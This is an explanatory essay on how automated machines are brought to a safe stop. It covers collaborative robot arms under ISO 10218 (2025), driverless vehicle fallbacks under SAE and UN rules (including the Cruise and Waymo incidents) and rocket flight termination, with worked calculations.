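Manufacturers often sell light robot arms as "collaborative robots", or cobots, but the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 avoids the term. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot as it leaves the factory, when it is still an incomplete machine. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), covers the "application", meaning the robot together with its tool, workpieces, program and supporting equipment. Only an application can be collaborative, because the risk depends on all of these. An arm that can safely hand someone a box of tissues may injure them with a hot metal bolt.

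The new edition absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on collaborative robots. The requirements for the application went into Part 2, and Part 1 lists the capabilities the robot itself needs. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) says the edition also includes guidance on grippers and on stations where people load parts by hand. Nelson Shea says ISO/TS 15066 will eventually become a standard of its own. ISO 10218 applies only to industrial workplaces.

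Part 1 also divides robots into two classes. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), written for INAIL, Italy's workplace accident insurer, describes them from the final drafts. A Class I robot has moving parts of at most 10 kg and can't move faster than 250 mm/s or press with more than 50 N, roughly the weight of 5 kg. These limits must follow from the robot's construction, so a stronger robot with a speed limit in its software doesn't qualify. Every other robot is Class II.

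The 2011 edition required only a few safety functions of the robot, while the new one requires more than 20. A Class II robot usually needs performance level d, but a Class I robot needs only level b because it can do little harm if its controls fail. For the complete application, level d is the default for the enabling switch and any protective stop, but IBF Solutions notes that a designer can deviate from a default level after a more thorough risk assessment.

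This can be a problem for a company that builds a Class I robot into a more dangerous application. Ferraro and colleagues give the example of a protective stop that combines a level b robot with a level c gripper. If the company knows only the levels, the combination counts as level b, and the company must improve the robot's part of the stop or add an independent safety function outside the robot.

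### What stops the arm and what lets it move again

| Method | What triggers the protective stop | What allows motion to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored standstill | A person enters the shared area, or the stationary arm moves | The person leaves the area |
| Hand guiding | The operator releases or fully squeezes the enabling switch, or the arm exceeds its speed limit | The operator holds the switch halfway and guides the arm again |
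| Speed and separation monitoring | The distance to a person falls below the minimum, or a sensor fails | The distance is large enough again |
| Power and force limiting | The robot detects contact, or the force exceeds its limit | Someone checks that nobody is trapped and restarts the robot |

A monitored standstill keeps the arm powered, as a category 2 stop does, and the robot can resume its program without a new start command once the area is empty. Ferraro and colleagues note that the 2025 edition no longer counts this as a collaborative capability, perhaps because the robot and the person never move at the same time. ISO has still kept the function.

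In hand guiding, the arm carries a load, such as a heavy windscreen, while an operator steers it into place by a handle. When the operator lets go, the arm stops and holds its position. It should return to automatic operation only after the operator has left the area. Class II robots always have an enabling device, but the builder may have to add one to a Class I robot.

A robot must not restart automatically after an emergency stop. After other stops, automatic restart is safe only if the sensors can detect a person anywhere one might be. If a worker kneels behind a pallet, a scanner may miss them and the arm may start moving towards them. If there are blind spots like this, someone should have to reset the system from a place where they can see the whole area.

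A robot should not resume by itself after contact with a person, because a drop in the measured force could mean that the person has moved away or that the arm has pushed them into a different position.

### How far away the robot must stop

Speed and separation monitoring has to stop the arm before the person can reach it. ISO/TS 15066 set out how to calculate the necessary distance, and the 2025 edition devotes a binding annex to the subject. The calculation adds the distances that the person and the robot cover before the robot has stopped, and then allows for what the sensors might miss:

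separation distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's braking distance + intrusion distance + measurement errors

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
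| Person's travel until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's travel before it begins to brake | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot's braking distance, at a steady deceleration | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion distance and errors in locating the person and the robot | Assumed | 0.30 m |
| Total | | 1.19 m |

The robot must therefore begin its stop when the person is about 1.2 metres away. More than half of this is the distance the person walks before the robot stops, which the designer can reduce only by making the robot stop sooner. If the arm stopped in 0.15 seconds, the required distance would be about 0.88 metres. These distances are for someone walking. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds before the arm stopped, and could run into it while it was still moving.

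The intrusion distance is how far a part of the body can reach past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. A small allowance is reasonable for a sensor that detects hands. A laser scanner near the floor detects only legs, and a person can lean forward and reach out while their feet are still outside the field. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, therefore adds at least 0.85 metres for this kind of sensor. With that allowance, the robot in the example would have to start stopping at 1.74 metres, plus measurement errors.

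The same standard specifies how far a light curtain must be from the danger:

distance = approach speed × total stopping time + intrusion allowance

For a curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide, the allowance is 0.13 metres. With the same 0.4 seconds and a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the curtain must be 0.77 metres from the danger. (For shorter distances, the standard assumes a hand moves at 2 m/s.) The formula leaves out the robot's travel because the designer measures from the point closest to the curtain that the arm can reach. If the arm can reach 1.3 metres from its base, the curtain must be about 2.1 metres from the base, even while the arm is working on the far side. Separation monitoring measures from the arm's current position, so a worker can use some of the floor that the arm isn't using.

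ISO 10218-2 cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 by date, so that edition still applies even though ISO has since published a newer one.

### How fast an arm may touch someone

Power and force limiting accepts that the arm will sometimes touch people and tries to keep the contact harmless. ISO/TS 15066 models the part of the body as a spring. When the arm hits it, the energy of the impact compresses the spring until the two are moving together. Setting ½μv² equal to F²/2k gives the highest permissible speed:

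v = F / √(μk)

Here F is the force limit for that part of the body and k is its stiffness. The effective mass μ combines the masses of the body part and the robot, and is always smaller than either: 1/μ = 1/m(body) + 1/m(robot). The specification defines m(robot) as half the mass of the moving parts plus the full load, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load counts as 15 kg.

| Quantity | Hand | Chest |
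|---|---|---|
| Force limit for a brief blow | 280 N | 280 N |
| Stiffness | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm |
| Mass of the body part | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Effective mass with this robot | 0.58 kg | 10.9 kg |
| Highest speed | 1.35 m/s | 0.54 m/s |

The hand can tolerate a faster blow than the chest because it is so light that the robot's arm knocks it aside. The chest is softer, but it has the weight of the torso behind it.

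The force limit applies to a broad contact surface. For a small surface, the designer multiplies the pressure limit by the contact area and uses the result as F. The pressure limit for a brief blow to the breastbone is 240 N/cm². If a corner of the gripper hits the breastbone over half a square centimetre, F is 120 N and the highest speed drops to 0.23 m/s. The specification permits no blow to the skull, forehead or face, so the layout has to keep people's heads out of the arm's path.

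These values come from the 2016 specification. ISO has moved the limits to Annex M of Part 2, which is informative, meaning that it offers guidance but is not binding. The list of main changes mentions the move but no new limits, which suggests that the old values carried over but does not confirm it. A designer should therefore take the figures from Annex M rather than the 2016 tables.

### When a stop leaves someone trapped

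The specification calls a contact "transient" if the body can move away from the blow, and "quasi-static" if the body is clamped against something, because the force can then continue. After the first half-second, the force limit for a quasi-static contact is 140 N on a hand or chest, half the limit for a transient one.

A protective stop does little to reduce the force of an impact. In the spring model, the force on the hand in the example peaks after about 4 milliseconds, and the force on the chest after about 33. A robot that takes 100 milliseconds to react would still be moving at full speed at either peak. The limits on speed and mass therefore have to keep the force down, and the stop then prevents the robot from hitting the person again or continuing to push.

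In a clamping accident the stop matters much more, but it can also prolong the injury. A hand lying on a steel table can't move aside, so the effective mass rises from 0.58 kg to the robot's full 15 kg. The permissible speed falls from 1.35 to 0.26 m/s, even with the higher limit for a brief blow and without counting any push from the motors. Each millimetre the arm moves after contact adds 75 N of force. An arm that stops 2 millimetres after contact presses on the hand with 150 N, and if its brakes then close, it keeps pressing until someone moves the arm.

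Because the distances are so small, the remedy is fairly simple: the arm can back off by a few millimetres after a contact, which removes the force. The designer can also let the joints go slack so that the person can push the arm away. Neither method works everywhere, since an arm that backs off can trap somebody else, and a vertical joint that goes slack may drop its load. Both parts of ISO 10218 therefore have a clause on moving the robot without drive power, and rescuers need to know how to do that before an accident. It is better still to leave enough space between the arm and fixed objects that a hand can't get trapped.

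People also have to notice an accident before they can stop the robot. In the first robot-related death in the United States, in 1979, a robot arm that retrieved parts struck a worker at a car plant. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, notes that the robot kept working and nobody found the victim for 30 minutes.

### What the contact limits are based on

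The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study of pain, whose final report appeared in December 2014. The researchers pressed a square metal probe, 14 millimetres wide with rounded edges, against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which it began to hurt. ISO/TS 15066 set the limit for each point at the 75th percentile of the readings, so most people would probably feel some pain before the pressure reached the limit. The force limits come from a separate review of published research.

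A more recent experiment shows how much people differ. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested 11 men aged 23 to 58. A researcher turned a crank to press metal probes 7, 14 and 24 millimetres wide against six places on the arm and hand. The force rose by about 5 N per second, and the volunteer flipped a switch at the first slight pain.

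Just above the elbow, pain began at an average of 20 N with the small probe, 64 N with the medium one and 32 N with the large one. The large probe needed less force than the medium one at every place Lucas and colleagues tested, although a larger probe spreads the load and would be expected to need more. They leave the reason to further studies. Until someone explains the result, it is a reason for caution about applying a limit measured with one probe to a gripper of another size.

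With the medium probe above the elbow, the average was 64 N and the standard deviation was 45 N. Repeated measurements on the same man in the same place typically varied by only about 14%, so most of the spread reflects differences between people. The study included only men, at the funder's request. Lucas and colleagues cite earlier research in which older people, younger women and people with obesity felt pain at lower pressures. The same limit may therefore hurt some workers and not others.

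The usual reply is that these limits concern pain, which begins well before injury. According to earlier work that Lucas and colleagues cite, injuring someone takes about three times as much force as causing slight pain. That margin is useful for the average person, but it may be small for some because people vary so much. ISO's limits already cover only working adults, and an employer who knows who will work beside the robot can set lower ones. Lucas and colleagues are collecting their data for a collision dummy with at least two layers of sensors, one for skin pain and one for deeper pain, so that companies can test robots without hurting anyone.

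In 2009 Sami Haddadin and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center reported on collision tests with dummies. They found that a blunt blow from a robot moving at up to about 2 m/s was unlikely to cause a life-threatening head injury, whatever the robot's weight, as long as the head could move freely. A heavy robot was far more dangerous if the head was clamped.

Sharp tools are a stronger objection, because a blade can cut deeply with very little force. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes how DLR also tested this with a lightweight arm holding tools such as a knife and a screwdriver. The researchers used animal tissue, artificial skin and, in some experiments, a human arm under controlled conditions. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue. Collision detection with an automatic stop can reduce the depth,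 but the robot must register a force before it stops, and by then a sharp point may already be through the skin. A designer can cover the blade whenever it isn't cutting, or keep people at a distance with separation monitoring or a guard. If none of these is possible, the application should not be collaborative, even if the arm is marketed that way.

### What the accident records show

Layne searched the descriptions of fatal work accidents in the United States for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each case. He found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck or otherwise touched the victim. Only seven involved mobile robots.

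At least 24 of the 41 people died during maintenance. Where the record described the task, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. This is a weakness of fences, which protect people only while they stay outside. For conventional robots, Layne recommends respecting the guarded area, and shutting down and locking out the power before any non-routine work. Lockout is still necessary when a scanner replaces the fence, because neither a protective stop nor an emergency stop can substitute for it.

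Deaths stayed at roughly seven to nine in each five-year period, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to about 400,000. The risk per robot has probably fallen, but we can't tell by how much from Layne's figures. The death count also depends on how "robot" is defined. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health had earlier identified 61 deaths for a period two years shorter, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017).

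Serious injuries follow a similar pattern. Sanders and colleagues, in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), found 77 accidents in reports to the US workplace safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mainly amputating fingers and breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues call for collision avoidance that can detect individual limbs, including hands, which a scanner at ankle height can't detect.

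The largest set of robot-related injury claims comes from Ohio. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, about 85% of which involved no more than a week off work. In one case, a worker reached under a driverless vehicle for a safety switch and a wheel ran over his hand. Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that the robot standards of 2006 to 2016 may have helped. They couldn't separate the effect of the standards from other causes because they didn't know how many robots were in use or how many hours people spent near them.

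The reviewers also classified 76% of the claims as collaborative, but that figure is weak evidence about robots designed to work without fences. Their category included ordinary tasks such as welding and material handling. They worked from accident descriptions of one to three sentences, and in 55% of the cases they could not tell whether the robot was in a cage. Most of the deaths in Layne's series also appeared to involve conventional industrial robots. These records therefore cannot show whether the contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 prevent injuries. To show that, accident reports would have to state which protective method was in use, how fast the arm was moving and whether it stopped.

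### Needless stops and cameras that recognise people

A robot that stops whenever someone comes near can lose much of the time that removing the fence was supposed to save. If people come within 1.2 metres of the arm 60 times an hour and each stop lasts five seconds, the arm stands still about 8% of the time. Many of these people will only be walking past. The lost time also gives workers a reason to disable the sensors.

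Slowing a robot down first avoids many stops. If the arm in the earlier example moved at 0.25 m/s and braked at the same rate, it would have to start stopping when a person was 0.61 metres away instead of 1.19. The controls can therefore slow the arm as someone approaches and stop it only if the person keeps coming. Moving a walkway by a metre may prevent even more stops, and it costs less than a better sensor.

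Better recognition would also help. A laser scanner responds to a trolley as it would to a leg, but a camera with a trained neural network can tell them apart and may also notice which way a person is walking. Suresh and colleagues see promise in computer vision for identifying hazards. However, it is hard to show that such a system is reliable enough to count as a safety function. Level d permits fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence through testing alone, a company would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 100 robots running day and night for nearly three and a half years. Retraining the network would put the earlier results in doubt. Errors may also be more common around some people, such as those who are crouching or wearing unusual clothing, so a low average failure rate could hide a high risk to a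 few workers.

Certified 3D cameras already exist, but they generally detect any object that enters a protected space and don't have to recognise it as a person. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour.

In the meantime, a designer can use an uncertified camera if its output can only make the robot more cautious. The camera can slow the arm or change its path, but a certified scanner remains able to stop it, and the minimum distance stays the same. If the camera misses a person, the scanner still triggers the protective stop. The scanner also keeps stopping the robot for trolleys, unless the camera has slowed or diverted the arm early enough to avoid the stop. Recovering the rest of the lost time would require letting the camera override the scanner,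 and the arm could then hit a person the camera had missed.

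## Bringing a driverless vehicle to a safe halt

A car that loses power on a motorway rolls on for hundreds of metres, and without steering it leaves its lane at the first bend. Braking within the lane is safer, but it leaves the car stopped in the path of fast traffic. Designers of driverless vehicles must therefore decide where the vehicle should stop as well as how.

The usual terms come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard from the engineering association SAE International that defines the "levels" of driving automation. It defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The driving that brings the vehicle to that condition is called the minimal risk manoeuvre.

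### Stop in the lane, pull over or drive on

Suppose a car has two computers and one fails while the car is travelling at 130 km/h. Stopping in its lane requires the least from the remaining equipment and takes nine seconds at a deceleration of 4 m/s². But a driver who comes up behind at 130 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 147 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until the last 100 metres, the second car hits it at about 93 km/h.

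Pulling over gets the car out of the way, but it requires a hard shoulder and working sensors on that side. The car could also slow to 60 km/h and drive two kilometres to the next exit, which takes two minutes. If the second computer fails once in 1,000 hours on average, the chance that it fails during those two minutes is about 1 in 30,000, probably a much smaller risk than standing in a motorway lane. This estimate does not hold if water is leaking into the wiring of both computers, and stopping immediately in the lane may then be better.

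*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, because the best option depends on what has failed. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) provides a framework for classifying stopping manoeuvres and choosing between them. Its first part covers the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

### Who performs the fallback

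SAE calls the response to a failure the "fallback". A fallback is also necessary when the vehicle leaves the conditions the system was designed for, for example when a vehicle using a motorway driving feature reaches the end of the motorway.

| Level | Who drives | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The driver, with support from the system | The driver, at once |
| 3 | The system, with a person ready to take over | That person, after a request from the system |
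| 4 | The system, under specified conditions | The system |
| 5 | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

At Level 3, the system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. It may be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself in some places, such as where there is a clear shoulder, but it doesn't have to do so everywhere. If the person never responds, or if a failure disables the driving system altogether, a separate vehicle function can brake the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy.

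SAE's definition allows a Level 4 vehicle to stop in its current path, but it is unclear whether a stop in a live lane should count as "minimal risk". A 2022 post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society proposes two terms to settle this. The attainable condition is the best that the vehicle's driving system can achieve at that moment, and the expected condition is what a sound driving system would achieve in the same vehicle on the same road.

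If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, no driving system could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is the best any system could do. But if a deer smashes the sensors, the car may have to stop in its lane only because it can no longer see whether the way to the shoulder is clear. The driving system has then failed, even though stopping in the lane is the best the damaged car can do.

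The post argues that without this distinction, the definition of Level 4 is circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever a system can manage, every system that can stop at all achieves it, which leaves no systems at Level 3. The post concedes that the boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. The distinction is still useful to a regulator, because without it a manufacturer could excuse a bad stopping place by saying the vehicle lacked a backup that the manufacturer itself had chosen not to install.

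### What must keep working after a fault

If the power assistance fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still press the brake pedal harder and turn the wheel by force. A driverless vehicle needs a second way to operate the brakes and the steering, so that both are fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault.

| Equipment | To stop in the lane | To pull over | To drive on to an exit |
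|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Needed | Needed | Needed, for repeated use |
| Steering | Enough to follow the lane | Enough to change lanes | Needed for several kilometres |
| Sensing | Possibly none, for a few seconds | A view of every lane the car must cross | A view all round, at reduced speed |
| Electrical power | About 10 seconds | Perhaps 30 seconds | Several minutes |
| Motor | Not needed | Often not needed, because the car is still rolling | Needed |

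A car can stop without working sensors if its computer constantly stores a stopping path for the next few seconds. If the cameras fail, a simple backup controller can follow the last stored path. At 50 km/h the car needs 24 metres and 3.5 seconds to stop, and little is likely to change in that time. At 130 km/h it needs 163 metres and nine seconds, which is long enough for another car to move into the path.

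SAE gives the example of a car that loses its main electrical supply and reaches a minimal risk condition on backup power. The backup can be small. If the computers, sensors and steering draw 2 kilowatts, a nine-second stop uses 5 watt-hours and a two-minute drive to an exit uses 67 watt-hours, about as much as a laptop battery holds. It is harder to keep the two supplies independent, so that a short circuit in one cannot drain the other.

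### Lane keeping under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 is the first international regulation for Level 3 driving. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads such as motorways, where there are no pedestrians or cyclists and a barrier separates the two directions of traffic. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but an amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

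When the system can't continue, it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must wait at least 10 seconds from the start of the prompt before beginning its minimal risk manoeuvre. After a severe failure, it may begin immediately. During the manoeuvre, the system slows the car, normally at no more than 4 m/s², with the hazard lights on.

| Speed | Distance during the request | Braking distance | Total | Time |
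|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 s |

At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, a car travels 361 metres during the 10-second request to the driver, assuming that it doesn't slow down. It covers more than half a kilometre in total before it stops, over two-thirds of it during the request. The wait gives someone who has been reading or watching a film time to look up and understand the traffic, but the system must be able to drive for another 10 seconds after reporting a problem.

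The amended regulation also lets the car change lanes during the manoeuvre so that it can stop outside the flow of traffic. The Chinese standard GB 44721:2026 requires a Level 3 system to be able to change lanes if its user fails to take over, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

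### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules for all kinds of automated driving systems, from motorway features to driverless vehicles in cities. The rules come in two parallel texts because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries under the 1958 agreement, most of which approve each vehicle type before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries under the 1998 agreement, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

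Both texts centre on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. For the fallback, a manufacturer might claim that the car can always leave a motorway lane after a single fault. It would then list the possible faults and support the claim for each with simulations, track tests and road trials. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver.

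According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits driverless vehicles, which meet more situations than any list of tests can cover. It also depends heavily on the assessor, because a manufacturer can argue well for the situations it has considered and still miss an important one.

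The new rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead of "minimal risk condition", and in May 2026 the drafters replaced a leftover "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". They most likely made the change because "minimal" overstates the safety of the result, since a car stopped in a motorway lane is at less risk than one driving blind but not at the lowest possible risk. Earlier changes in wording fit this explanation. In February 2020 UN experts preferred "minimal" to "minimum" because the manoeuvre depends on road conditions and the best available solution, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV status report* (2020). BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) shows that the definition changed within six months from a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised" to one that a vehicle reaches in order to reduce the risk of a crash.

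The rules state when a vehicle must reach the condition, but not how or where. Under proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The guidance lists stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking space as possible outcomes, without ranking them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the drafters dropped a further explanation because they had not fully explored how fallbacks would differ between the two classes of system the rules cover.

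This gap carries over into reporting. Manufacturers must report cases in which a system fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April 2026 comment in which SAE pointed out that this requirement doesn't cover a vehicle that reaches the condition in an unsafe place, which the regulation doesn't define, or that has conflicts with other road users on the way. A car that stopped across the exit of a fire station, for example, would not have to be reported as a failure. The monitoring rules cover collisions in any case, but a regulator who wants to prevent collisions also needs to know about unsafe stops that didn't lead to one.

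The two texts take effect differently. A global technical regulation exists as soon as the forum has voted for it, but NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency, explains that each country must then adopt all or part of it into national law or give notice that it cannot. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that Regulation 185 would enter into force in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, contradicts this. It gives countries six months to object, and the regulation enters into force on about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

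### When pulling over was the wrong choice

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked but ran her over and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h before it stopped again. She survived with severe injuries.

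Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, published its report in January 2024, with a technical reconstruction by the engineering firm Exponent. The car had detected a collision but classified it as a side impact. Clearing the lane is sensible after a minor side impact, and the car did what its designers intended in that case. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay stopped after this kind of collision.

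The failure was that the car relied on its own wrong diagnosis and moved again. Its brakes and steering worked, so extra hardware would not have helped. After an emergency stop, a factory machine stays stopped until a person resets it. Designers of driverless cars dropped this rule because a car that waits for a person blocks the road.

A requirement to hold still could be kept for collisions. If a car has touched something and can't tell what, it should stay where it is until a person has looked, either on the spot or through cameras that show the ground around and beneath it. A car on a level crossing or next to a fire would need an exception. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) already contains a rule of this kind for cars that park themselves. Such a car must go directly to the minimal risk condition when it recognises that it is damaged,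 and it may leave that condition if a driver switches it to manual mode and drives it. The rule is easier to accept in a car park, where the speed limit for these systems is 30 km/h and a stationary car obstructs few people.

Cruise also failed to tell regulators promptly and fully about the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation three weeks after the collision, and the company later admitted filing a false report with the federal government. The case shows why SAE's point about reporting matters. Cruise's car reached a stable, stopped condition, but all the harm in the second phase occurred while it was getting there.

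### When a whole fleet stops

A single driverless car that stops in its lane is a nuisance, but a shared cause can stop hundreds at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo, the city's largest operator of driverless taxis, had to suspend its service after its cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic.

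Waymo explained three days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 800 cars are on the road and ten assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. During a power cut, each moving car reaches a junction with unlit signals every three minutes and asks for confirmation at one in five, or four times an hour. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 3,200 requests an hour. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the backlog levels off when 300 cars are moving and 500 are standing at junctions. If the cars asked at one junction in twenty,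 they would send 800 requests an hour and there would be almost no queue.

Asking a person for confirmation is a reasonable precaution for a single car, but in a power cut the whole fleet relies on the same few people at the same moment. Waymo said that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer checks. This shortens the queue for confirmation, but the cars' software has to be good enough to handle more crossings without it.

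Lost connections can have the same effect. In July 2022 *Wired* reported, citing internal messages, that nearly 60 Cruise cars had stopped across San Francisco over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a company server. A machine on the packing line is fail-safe if it stops when its link fails, but a taxi that does so may block a crossing, and other taxis nearby stop at the same time. A better design lets each car finish its trip or park without a connection.

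The same applies to a deliberate stop. An operator that discovers a dangerous software error may want to halt every car at once, but making them brake immediately would leave some in tunnels, on tram tracks and in front of hospitals. Having them park at the next suitable place would take a few minutes longer but keep the streets open. Only an error in the driving itself, such as a failure to recognise pedestrians, would justify braking immediately.

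### Fire engines and remote helpers

When a driverless car stops in a bad place, firefighters and police officers suffer most. By August 2023, the San Francisco fire department had counted more than 50 incidents, including cars that blocked fire engines or drove into emergency scenes. A human driver will usually move when a firefighter shouts, but an empty car needs some other way to receive the instruction.

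Under the UN rules, a driving system must have strategies to detect and respond to instructions from police officers and others who direct traffic. A British proposal for guidance on the rules gives examples, including pulling over, moving out of the way and avoiding a particular road (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The manufacturer may also rely on remote staff or let the officer drive the car. An officer who drives the car needs to know how to take control, and each manufacturer may have its own method. A common method would help, for the same reason that every emergency stop button is red on yellow.

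Remote staff usually advise the car rather than drive it. An assistant might confirm that a lane is closed or draw a path around a parked lorry, while the car keeps steering, braking and detecting pedestrians. At 50 km/h a car covers 7 metres during a half-second delay, so someone driving it over a mobile network would be reacting to out-of-date video. The delay matters little if the car is stationary and waiting for advice, unless the assistant is busy or the network has also failed.

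The UN working group left remote assistance and connectivity for later. GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the latest date for the group's final draft amendments. Until then, manufacturers have to show in their safety cases that there are enough remote assistants. A calculation based on an average day would not have accounted for the San Francisco power cut.

### Autonomous machines off the road

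The European Union's Machinery Regulation covers driverless dumpers in quarries and robotic harvesters. It excludes road vehicles and agricultural tractors, but not machinery mounted on them. For autonomous mobile machinery, the regulation introduces a "supervisory function" that lets a person monitor the machine remotely without steering it all the time.

The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or bring it to a safe position and state. These actions must be possible only while the supervisor can see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or on a screen, and while the machine's protective devices are operating. The machine must send the supervisor enough information for a full and accurate view of what it is doing, and give an alert when a dangerous situation calls for intervention. If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

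The third action helps when a machine has halted in a dangerous place. A loaded dumper on a steep haul road depends on its brakes until somebody moves it, so the supervisor can send it to level ground. If a harvester has halted in a burning field, the supervisor can send it to the edge of the field. The supervisor must see the area, to reduce the risk of sending the machine towards a person they haven't noticed.

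The last rule makes the machine depend on its link, which the Cruise outage showed to be a bad idea for taxis. The rule is much easier to justify in a quarry, where the operator can keep the public out, there are few dumpers, and a dumper that loses its signal and stops mostly delays other dumpers. The link must still be good enough for the terrain, because an owner whose machine keeps stopping behind heaps of gravel has a strong reason to bypass the function.

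## Ending the flight of a rocket or drone

A driverless car can nearly always stop somewhere, even if the place is bad, but a rocket under power can only keep flying or fall. Engineers therefore equip rockets with a flight termination system, which ends the flight before the vehicle can endanger people, often by blowing open the propellant tanks.

Destroying the rocket can be the safe outcome because the unburnt propellant in an intact rocket may explode if it hits a town. If explosive charges open the tanks at high altitude, the propellant disperses and the pieces fall roughly where the rocket was already heading. These pieces can still kill people, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, assumes in its guidance that every termination leads to some dangerous impacts, because no known system vaporises all the debris. The safe state is therefore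 debris falling where there are no people, and the system has to act while the debris can still land in such a place.

The FAA's guidance, *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), uses the broader term "flight abort", which also covers a pilot diverting to another landing site. The guidance deals with risk to the public and critical property, not to people on board, although the designer may delay destroying the vehicle so that part of it can escape.

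### Where the rocket would land

The quantity that matters most is the instantaneous impact point, the place where the rocket would land if its thrust ended now. Suppose a rocket is 50 km up, climbing at 1,000 m/s and moving out to sea at 1,500 m/s. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's curvature, the time it would take to come down is:

fall time = (climb speed + √(climb speed² + 2 × gravity × height)) ÷ gravity

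This gives 245 seconds until impact, so the impact point is 368 km away. If the engines burn for one more second and add 20 m/s to the horizontal speed and 10 m/s to the climb speed, the rocket moves 1.5 km farther out to sea, but the impact point moves 10 km. After three seconds, the impact point has moved about 31 km. If it is moving towards an inhabited island, a system that needs three seconds to end the thrust must therefore start at least 31 km earlier along the impact point's path than one that acts instantly.

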